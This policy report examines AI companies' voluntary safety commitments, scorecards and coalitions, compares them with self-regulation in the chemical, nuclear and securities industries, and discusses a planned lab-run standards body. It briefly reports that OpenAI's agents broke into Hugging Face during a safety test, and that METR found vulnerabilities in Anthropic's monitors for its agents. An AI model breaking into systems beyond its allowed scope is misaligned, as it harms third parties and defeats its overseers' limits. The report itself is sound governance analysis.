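The reviewers were hardest on plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, for which the best grade was D+. They also found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, which may make those testers less independent.

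The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only what companies disclose. Its 100 indicators cover training data, computing power, the model's properties and its effects after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. That year IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

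Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. The rise in 2024 was also partly due to a change of method that let companies submit reports containing information they hadn't published before. For the 2025 edition, the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

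Transparency doesn't guarantee safety. IBM, the most transparent company in 2025, scored only 53 per cent on the White House commitments and zero on having testers attack its models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time doesn't exist.

### Members and non-members

The table below compares FMF members with other companies in each study. Wang and colleagues published the averages in the first row. The next three rows are simple means of the companies' published scores.

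| Study | FMF members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, end of 2024 | 74% (6 companies) | 41% (10) |
| Safety frameworks, 2025 | 24% (6) | 14% (6) |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 2.04 (4) | 1.07 (4) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 2.07 (4) | 0.64 (5) |
| Transparency index, 2025 | In the middle of the ranking (5) | Three well above them, three well below, two similar |

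Chance is a poor explanation for the first row, where all six members scored higher than all ten non-members. Randomly shuffling the 16 scores would put the members in the top six places only about once in 8,000 tries.

But the six FMF members were also all in the first group of companies to sign the White House commitments, in July 2023. The only other company in that group was Inflection, which scored 37 per cent, so members can be compared with only one non-member that signed at the same time. Early signatories may have been the companies that already cared most about safety or expected the most scrutiny.

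FMF membership also raised the scores directly. One of the 30 questions was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks. Seven companies earned the point, mostly by belonging to the FMF. Without this question, the gap between members and non-members shrinks only slightly, from 34 percentage points to 32. The FMF's entry conditions probably bias the comparison more, because applicants need safety guidelines and the researchers rewarded companies for publishing them.

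The gap between FMF members' and non-members' framework grades depends heavily on which companies are in the sample. G42, a non-member, scored higher than four of the six members. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the members' average falls to 19 per cent, only five points above the non-members'. But Stelling and colleagues left out six companies, all non-members, that had promised a framework but not published one. Counting each as zero would halve the non-members' average to 7 per cent.

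In the AI Safety Index, the gap between FMF members and non-members widened because the non-members' scores fell. The members' average barely moved, and Meta was the only member to improve. If the FMF were steadily raising its members' standards, their scores should have risen, although the two editions are only seven months apart.

Amazon and Meta come closest to a before-and-after test. Both joined the FMF in May 2024, the month the second transparency index came out. By the next edition, Amazon's score had fallen by 2 points and Meta's by 29. Founding members' scores fell too: Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6 and OpenAI's by 14. Joining the FMF probably didn't make Meta more secretive, since the indicators changed and Meta reorganised between editions. But the scores don't support the idea that membership makes companies more open.

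Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company values transparency, and much less to industry-wide incentives. If so, the FMF has not created a strong shared expectation about disclosure, even among companies that meet regularly to discuss safety.

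### Commitments that changed

Anthropic made the best-known revision. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic would now consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead", as *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026) reports.

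The earlier promise was weaker than it sounded, because the May 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to act. Still, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stelling and colleagues gave the company some credit for explaining its reasons at length, which makes those reasons easier for outsiders to challenge.

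Anthropic became more open to outside scrutiny in the same period. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on how the company selects external reviewers and what access they get. METR has since reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI that automates research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objects that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In March 2026 METR also announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic would be unlikely to invite such scrutiny if it only wanted good publicity.

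xAI weakened its framework between the draft of February 2025 and the final version of August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline. In the draft, it promised that outsiders would test its safeguards. The final version says only that xAI may give qualified testers unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats became a statement that it may do so. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. By then it had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft thresholds, without the public document on test results that its framework had promised. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

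Google DeepMind's third framework was broader than its second but less precise. It added harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. However, the second framework had a threshold for AI that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The third refers only to "historical rates" and gives no figure. The second named three internal councils that would review decisions, while the third mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The third also allows Google DeepMind to justify a release by arguing that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. The company did not publish a clear reason for these changes either.

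OpenAI also dropped a "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk, which was in the 2023 trial version of its framework but isn't mentioned in later versions. The Future of Life Institute counts OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that have weakened or abandoned promises to pause. But Meta tightened other parts of its policy. It published more detail on how it identifies risks, ran more tests and offered rewards to outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

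Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, neither had published the framework it had promised.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the July index as evidence that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. California's SB 53 was already in force by then, but a company could still legally revise its framework to weaken a promise to pause.

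Stelling and colleagues discuss these revisions but record no response from the FMF. They do cite a 2025 FMF publication warning that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic later gave a similar reason, so the FMF would have struggled to criticise Anthropic without contradicting its own paper.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all said they would support a slowdown or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers depended on other well-funded developers, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the three defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it. A coalition might help developers agree on such terms. The FMF could discuss them among its members, but these do not include xAI or any Chinese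 developer.

### Whether the scores reward disclosure or safety

Companies can object that these scores measure paperwork. A developer that protects its model weights very well might score zero because it keeps the details secret, while a less careful competitor earns the point by describing its security well on a web page. Much evidence supports this objection. Companies that prepared their own reports for the transparency index scored considerably higher than those that didn't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) suggested fairly easy ways for companies to raise their scores, such as Anthropic publishing its full whistleblowing policy. In its 2026 edition, the Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

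The researchers have a good reply for frameworks. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework exists partly so that outsiders can see what a company will do and hold it to that. Accountability is the purpose of making detailed promises, even though a company may fear that they will expose it to lawsuits. If the published document describes inadequate precautions, outsiders have no reason to assume that better ones exist in private. The reply is weaker for the White House commitments, because only one of the eight required companies to report anything publicly. Wang and colleagues answer that companies could reveal more about many of their practices without harming security or profits, and that future commitments should require public reports.

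Grading a company's documents can also make the company look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues note that a framework gets the same score whether or not the company follows it, as the release of Grok 4 illustrates.

The AI Safety Index partly separates what companies say from what they do. One of its six areas covers current harm, using tests of models' behaviour and records of serious incidents. Another covers information sharing. When the July 2026 letter grades are converted into points, FMF members lead non-members by about 1.6 points on information sharing but only about 1.0 on current harm. Meta's grade for current harm is also lower than those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Disclosure therefore seems to account for part of the members' lead, though probably not all of it. The reviewers also considered evidence beyond written policies when they had it. They thought Meta's whistleblowing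 policy was reasonable but lowered its grade because the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

Testing the models directly avoids much of the problem, because a company can't improve its results by publishing another policy. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker launched by December 2026 that measures how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Results differed widely between models, and the worst were among open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. But model tests can't establish whether a developer guards the weights, pays for independent audits or would stop training if its own thresholds required it, so someone would have to inspect the company to find out.

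## Theory and the record of older industries

Grades can't separate a coalition's effect from the kind of company that joins it. Researchers have been better able to separate the two in older industries, which have more companies, longer histories and, for American chemicals, public data on every large plant. Voluntary programmes in these industries did little to reduce pollution when nobody checked on the members, and adding outside auditors later did not always solve the problem. The most admired programme, in American nuclear power, was backed by a regulator that could close plants.

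### Why companies join and why they cheat

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) compares a voluntary environmental programme to a club. Members spend money on something that benefits everyone, such as cleaner air. In return, they can use the programme's name to persuade customers, investors and regulators that they are responsible. Non-members can't use the name, and one member's use of it leaves no less for the others. A company should therefore join if the gain in reputation and any other benefits, such as gentler treatment by regulators, are worth more than the cost of following the rules.

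However, Prakash and Potoski point out in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that joining and complying are separate decisions. If outsiders can't see who follows the rules, a company can gain the reputation that comes with joining without doing the work.

Suppose ten companies could join a programme. Complying would cost $4 million a year for each of the five that are already careful and $12 million for each of the five that are careless. Membership is worth $10 million a year to each company if every member complies, and its value falls in proportion to the share of members who don't. The table gives one company's yearly gain, in millions of dollars, when the other careful companies have joined and comply.

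| Choice | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Join and comply | 6 | −2 |
| Join and ignore the rules; nobody checks | 8 | 8.3 |
| Join and ignore the rules; inspections and a penalty | −2 | −1.7 |

Without checks, both kinds of company do best by joining and ignoring the rules. Once all five careless companies do this, only half the members comply and membership is worth $5 million. A careful company that still complies keeps $1 million of that, but would have $4 million if it stopped. If every company reasons this way, nobody complies, and membership becomes worthless as soon as outsiders notice.

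The last row adds inspectors, who have a 50 per cent chance each year of catching a company that breaks the rules, and a $20 million penalty for each company caught. Cheating therefore costs an average of $10 million a year in penalties. The careful companies comply, the careless ones stay out, and membership keeps its full value. Inspections achieve nothing if the penalty is too small. With a penalty of $2 million, a careful company would gain $7 million by cheating and only $6 million by complying.

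Very small clubs can sometimes work without inspectors. In a club of two careful companies, one that stopped complying would halve the value of its membership to $5 million, less than the $6 million it gets by complying. In a club of six careful companies, cheating would still be more profitable than complying, because a single cheat would do much less damage to the club's reputation.

Potoski and Prakash describe three ways to discourage cheating: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. They also discuss two other theories of voluntary programmes. In the first, members change because they meet regularly, learn from one another and come to share a sense of proper behaviour, so formal penalties may be unnecessary. In the second, companies set up programmes mainly to head off regulation. The chemical industry's programme came close to testing the first theory, because it relied on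 persuasion for its first 15 years.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the 1980s with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. The policy researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

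Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. For example, a company had to run a programme to reduce its waste but chose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it never expelled a company for falling short.

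King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether self-regulation worked without formal penalties. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. They classed plants that emitted more than predicted as dirty and those that emitted less as clean.

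Companies that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than similar companies. From 1990 to 1996 they also improved more slowly relative to their branch of the industry. King and Lenox then compared the years before and after the programme started. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a trade association could have made the programme look successful by quoting only the members' falling totals.

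The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They predicted whether a plant's owner would be a member using facts such as the characteristics of the owner's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so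 the members' plants were roughly three and a half years behind.

The same two researchers got a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a figure of only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. PIRG's *Irresponsible Care* counted more than 25,000 accidents at member companies' plants between 1990 and 2003 and found no decline, but the campaign group looked only at members, so it couldn't tell whether they would have had more accidents without the programme.

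One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment. A company therefore has a strong reason to use other members' advice on preventing explosions, even if nobody checks, whereas reducing emissions mostly benefits its neighbours.

### What outside auditors changed

After the first critical studies appeared, the industry argued that the studies described an outdated programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. The association then required every member to hire accredited auditors to visit the member's headquarters and some of its plants. Certification began in 2005. All members had to complete it by the end of 2007 and must renew it every three years.

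*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with others before and after the change. It found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. These results don't prove that certification had no effect, but neither measure of conduct showed one.

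The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether it polluted less. Companies may also have had less left to improve. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, cites an estimate that American laws covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

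Responsible Care did achieve one of its aims, protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), studied how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and afterwards it was negligible. Other companies were protected when the company that had the accident was a member, and non-members benefited as much as members.

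This only partly fits the club theory. Much of the benefit went to the whole industry, so a company could enjoy it without joining. Investors also seem to have given members credit that their emissions didn't justify. A programme can therefore reassure people about an industry without making it cleaner, which may reduce the pressure for rules that would.

### ISO 14001

Certification has a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. By 2010 about 250,000 facilities in 155 countries were certified. The standard doesn't set a limit on pollution, but to be certified a plant must set up procedures for identifying and managing its environmental effects and let an outside auditor inspect them.

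*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's study of about 3,700 American facilities, found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. According to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues, the two most systematic comparisons of emissions both found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. A third study found a weak effect in the opposite direction. Several of the early favourable studies are unreliable because they relied on surveys probably answered by the managers who had chosen certification. In their later review, Potoski and Prakash describe the improvement as modest and cite supporting evidence from countries including Japan, Turkey, Israel and India.

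The chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001, and both involve an outside audit, so the difference in results may have more to do with who gets certified. Chemical companies had to accept the audits to stay in their trade association, whereas plants usually choose ISO 14001 or adopt it because a customer insists. American car manufacturers, for example, require it of their main suppliers. A supplier that could lose its biggest contract has a stronger reason to take the audit seriously than a company whose association has never expelled anyone. But some plants that volunteer might have improved without certification, and researchers can only partly correct for this.

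### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants, so they had good reason to act together. INPO's first chairman said that each company licensed to run a reactor was "a hostage of each other licensee", a phrase that gave the best-known book on the subject its title.

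Rees conducted more than 100 interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with much of the transformation that followed. INPO's inspectors, who include staff on loan from other electricity companies, visit every plant about every two years. In 2011 they covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

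INPO grades the plants and keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives learn how they compare with one another. An executive who had watched the process for years told Claims Journal that chief executives are "really challenged by their peers" over their results. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets them.

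The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, reinforces the peer pressure. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC carried out its own inspections, and in one case ordered the plant to shut down. INPO rarely needed to punish companies itself because they knew the NRC could act if they ignored a bad inspection.

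How much of the improvement INPO caused is hard to measure. Every American nuclear operator came under its inspections, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Some people dispute that the improvement was as large as the industry and the regulator claimed. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of favouring the industry and of leaving some high-priority safety problems open for nearly 20 years.

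Changes in ownership may also have improved safety, but they came about 20 years after INPO began, too late to explain the changes Rees described. Around the turn of the century, regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies that had to compete on price. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner that depends on selling power has a commercial reason to prevent breakdowns. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared sold reactors with unsold ones and found that safety improved after the sales. Her summary for LSE (2014) lists fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure for workers and fewer unplanned changes in power, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems in the data on emergency shutdowns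 and found a much smaller effect, which disappeared when 2008 and 2009 were left out.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. The commission concluded that the American Petroleum Institute, which already wrote safety standards for the oil industry, could not do so reliably because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every company could easily meet. The government had adopted many of these standards as regulations, so the regulations had the same weaknesses. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters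 as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both.

Oil companies, like nuclear operators, need the government's permission to work, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* points out. But differences between the industries make INPO hard to copy. American reactors had only 26 owners, while the oil industry had far more operators. For decades most reactor owners sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor.

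### FINRA

FINRA has more formal power over its members than INPO or the chemical association. In 1938 Congress allowed securities dealers to regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The dealers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

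Members face a real chance of inspection and punishment. FINRA's 970 routine examinations in 2025 would cover about 30 per cent of its member firms if it examined no firm twice. It barred 187 people that year, about 3 in every 10,000 of those registered. A rate this low could mean that most brokers behave well or that FINRA misses a lot, and the figures don't show which. Researchers have few similar non-members to compare with members, because the law requires most brokers to join.

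Its history includes serious failures. NASD used to both own the Nasdaq stock market and police the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers were avoiding certain prices, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to enforce its own rules against the dealers. Outsiders could detect the problem because the prices were public, and NASD had to reform because a public regulator could punish it.

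The supervisor can fail too. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA, and before that to its predecessor, NASD. Examiners from both visited the firm but did not uncover his fraud before it collapsed in December 2008. FINRA said the fraud had taken place in Madoff's investment advisory business, which was outside its authority. The SEC did have authority over that business and had received detailed warnings for years, but it also missed the fraud.

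FINRA also can't always impose its heaviest penalty, expulsion, on its own. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred it from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it likely that a private body could not lawfully put a company out of business without a government agency's review. A proposal to give an AI coalition similar powers would raise the same legal question.

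### Whether AI meets the conditions

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, have an impartial party check compliance, and give members a forum for revising the rules. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and the other AI coalitions already provide forums, but they have much more trouble drawing on outside pressure and arranging impartial checks.

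AI developers do share some reputational risk. California's officials cited incidents at particular companies to justify stricter rules for the whole industry, much as Bhopal and Three Mile Island hurt uninvolved companies. Rivals don't necessarily benefit from a competitor's failure. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than the recalling company's. But the risk is uneven. King and Lenox found that companies focused on chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care than diversified ones, which had less to lose from the industry's bad name. By the same reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI should care more about AI's reputation than Amazon or Meta do, since those two have large businesses outside it.

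Conduct is much harder to observe in AI than in chemicals. The law made every large chemical plant report its emissions, and without that data King and Lenox could not have shown that Responsible Care wasn't working. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent public database, and California keeps much of what developers report to it out of public records. Regular public figures on a few outcomes, such as serious security breaches or the number of releases that safety reviews delayed, would do more than another published policy to expose a company that ignores its promises.

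The White House has told frontier developers to hire auditors, and California may require them to, so more auditors are coming. The chemical industry's experience suggests that the added audits could change little if they check only whether a company has procedures. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, look at how people run a nuclear plant, and a bad result has consequences.

The FMF's sanctions are weak. The most it could do is expel a member, and the other benefits of membership, such as shared warnings about attacks, are probably too small to make expulsion a strong deterrent. Competition law also makes it risky for rivals to punish one another. California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation is a stronger sanction because a public authority can seek it. But that is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the large developers the law covers, and a company that gained more than the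 fine by releasing a model early might accept it.

The FMF has only six members, which should make cooperation easier. But they compete much harder than INPO's early members did, and they also face rivals outside the FMF, such as xAI and the Chinese developers.

The threat of government intervention is the condition that has changed most. The European Commission can now enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and members of Congress have proposed a US agency that could block dangerous models. Potoski and Prakash note that a programme founded to avoid regulation can later become a serious one, and a credible threat of intervention gives the FMF's members a reason to let that happen. For now, a developer that left the FMF would keep the same legal right to release its models, whereas a nuclear operator that ignored INPO risked losing permission to run its plant.

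## The 2026 plan for a standards authority run by the labs

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body that would set more detailed safety rules than the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does. At first they wanted the federal government to supervise it. When the White House couldn't agree on a plan, they reportedly decided to go ahead by themselves, tentatively calling the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). By early December there was no sign that SAFA had launched, and nobody had explained what would happen to a company that broke its rules.

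### How the plan lost its government supervisor

Mark Thomas proposed an early version of the idea in an April essay, which called on Congress to turn the FMF into a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation of AI in June. Google proposed a body called a "FARO", with the same structure as FINRA, the brokers' SRO. Thomas's proposal came first, but Google could easily have chosen this model without reading him, because FINRA is the best-known American SRO.

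The companies also had a recent reason to want predictable rules. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and Thomas thinks neither side was happy with this improvised approach.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal on 14 July, according to the Chinese financial news report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026). He wanted the United States to lead a standards body like FINRA instead of creating a new federal agency. The body would test the most powerful AI systems under federal supervision before their public release. The industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need excellent engineers and a lot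 of computing power. Hassabis told Axios he wanted it running before the end of the year.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator of frontier AI. The regulator would follow FINRA's model and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan at the end of July.

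The federal plan then stalled. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the White House drafted an executive order that did not win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

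Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body by 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The matter had become more urgent that summer after a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model hub, during a safety test, and several researchers resigned from leading companies with warnings about the technology.

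OpenAI has confirmed only the outline of the plan. On 15 September it said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Unnamed people gave The Information nearly all the other details for a report published on 24 September, including the tentative name, the hope of launching by early 2027 and the decision to do without government oversight. Most later coverage repeats that report, so it adds little independent confirmation.

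### The supervised body that Thomas designed

Neither Hassabis nor the Treasury had explained in much detail how a FINRA for AI would work. Thomas did in July, and his design includes much that SAFA's founders would leave out.

Congress would require every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations to join, a threshold close to the one in California's SB 53. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so Thomas expects a capability test to replace it eventually. The government supervisor would set the threshold, because existing members might otherwise set it to suit themselves.

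Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. The member companies would jointly elect the industry governors, which would make it harder for one company to push through a rule that hurt only its rivals. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. Terms would last longer than four years, and only the board could remove its members. These protections matter to Thomas because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and he thinks a private board could resist political pressure better than an agency could.

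If the supervisor believed, for example, that developers weren't testing their models' hacking abilities enough, it could ask the SRO for a rule by a fixed date. The SRO's technical staff would draft the rule and the board would vote on it, but it would take effect only after the supervisor approved it. If the SRO missed the deadline or proposed something inadequate, the supervisor could impose its own rule. Thomas expects companies to prefer writing the rule themselves, so this threat should keep the SRO working.

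A separate team of examiners would check developers' conduct at every stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models used only within a company would also have to pass safety tests. If a company disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. The company could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests, and the supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of models already on sale.

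Thomas estimates that each good AI engineer would cost about $1 million a year. At that price, the FMF's 2025 revenue would have paid for three. His SRO would raise its money by charging companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten the SRO by withholding fees.

Thomas would build the supervisor on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests frontier models. He prefers it to the SEC, which has long experience with SROs but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The supervisor would also keep a register of approved open-weight models. Foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules but could not vote on them. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still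 reach a banned foreign model, and expects the rules to work better on businesses.

### What SAFA would do

According to 李, SAFA would support external testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices and set qualifications for independent auditors and the organisations that employ them.

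SAFA standards could be especially useful for making the labs' old promises specific. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research with a figure, then replaced the figure with a vague reference to historical rates. If a SAFA standard set a numerical threshold and a way of measuring it, an auditor could check whether a model had reached it. The standard's value would depend on whether the labs chose a threshold that might one day restrict them.

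The table compares Thomas's design with the plan for SAFA as journalists described it in September.

| | Thomas's supervised SRO | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Act of Congress | Agreement among companies |
| Supervisor | An agency built from CAISI | None |
| Members | Every developer above the threshold | Undecided |
| Who defines "frontier" | The supervisor | SAFA itself |
| Tests | Required before release and for internal use | Standards for outside tests; SAFA may also run its own |
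| Penalties | Extra tests, fines, suspension of a model | Not set out |
| Exception from competition law | Yes, in the statute | None reported |

Without penalties, SAFA would resemble the FMF with a larger staff and more detailed documents. The companies could strengthen it by signing contracts that let SAFA inspect and fine them, as firms in other industries have done. None of the reports mentions such a contract.

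Membership is just as unsettled. Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to face SAFA's first assessments, although they might later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models qualify for assessment. This is the arrangement Thomas warned against, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could define the frontier to burden a rival or exempt one of their own models. Some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will become a barrier to competitors that did not help write its standards.

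The planners also disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI does some of this work, but members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models. Some want SAFA to run its own tests in addition to CAISI's. Two testers could catch more problems than one, but if their results conflicted, a developer would be tempted to rely on the more favourable result.

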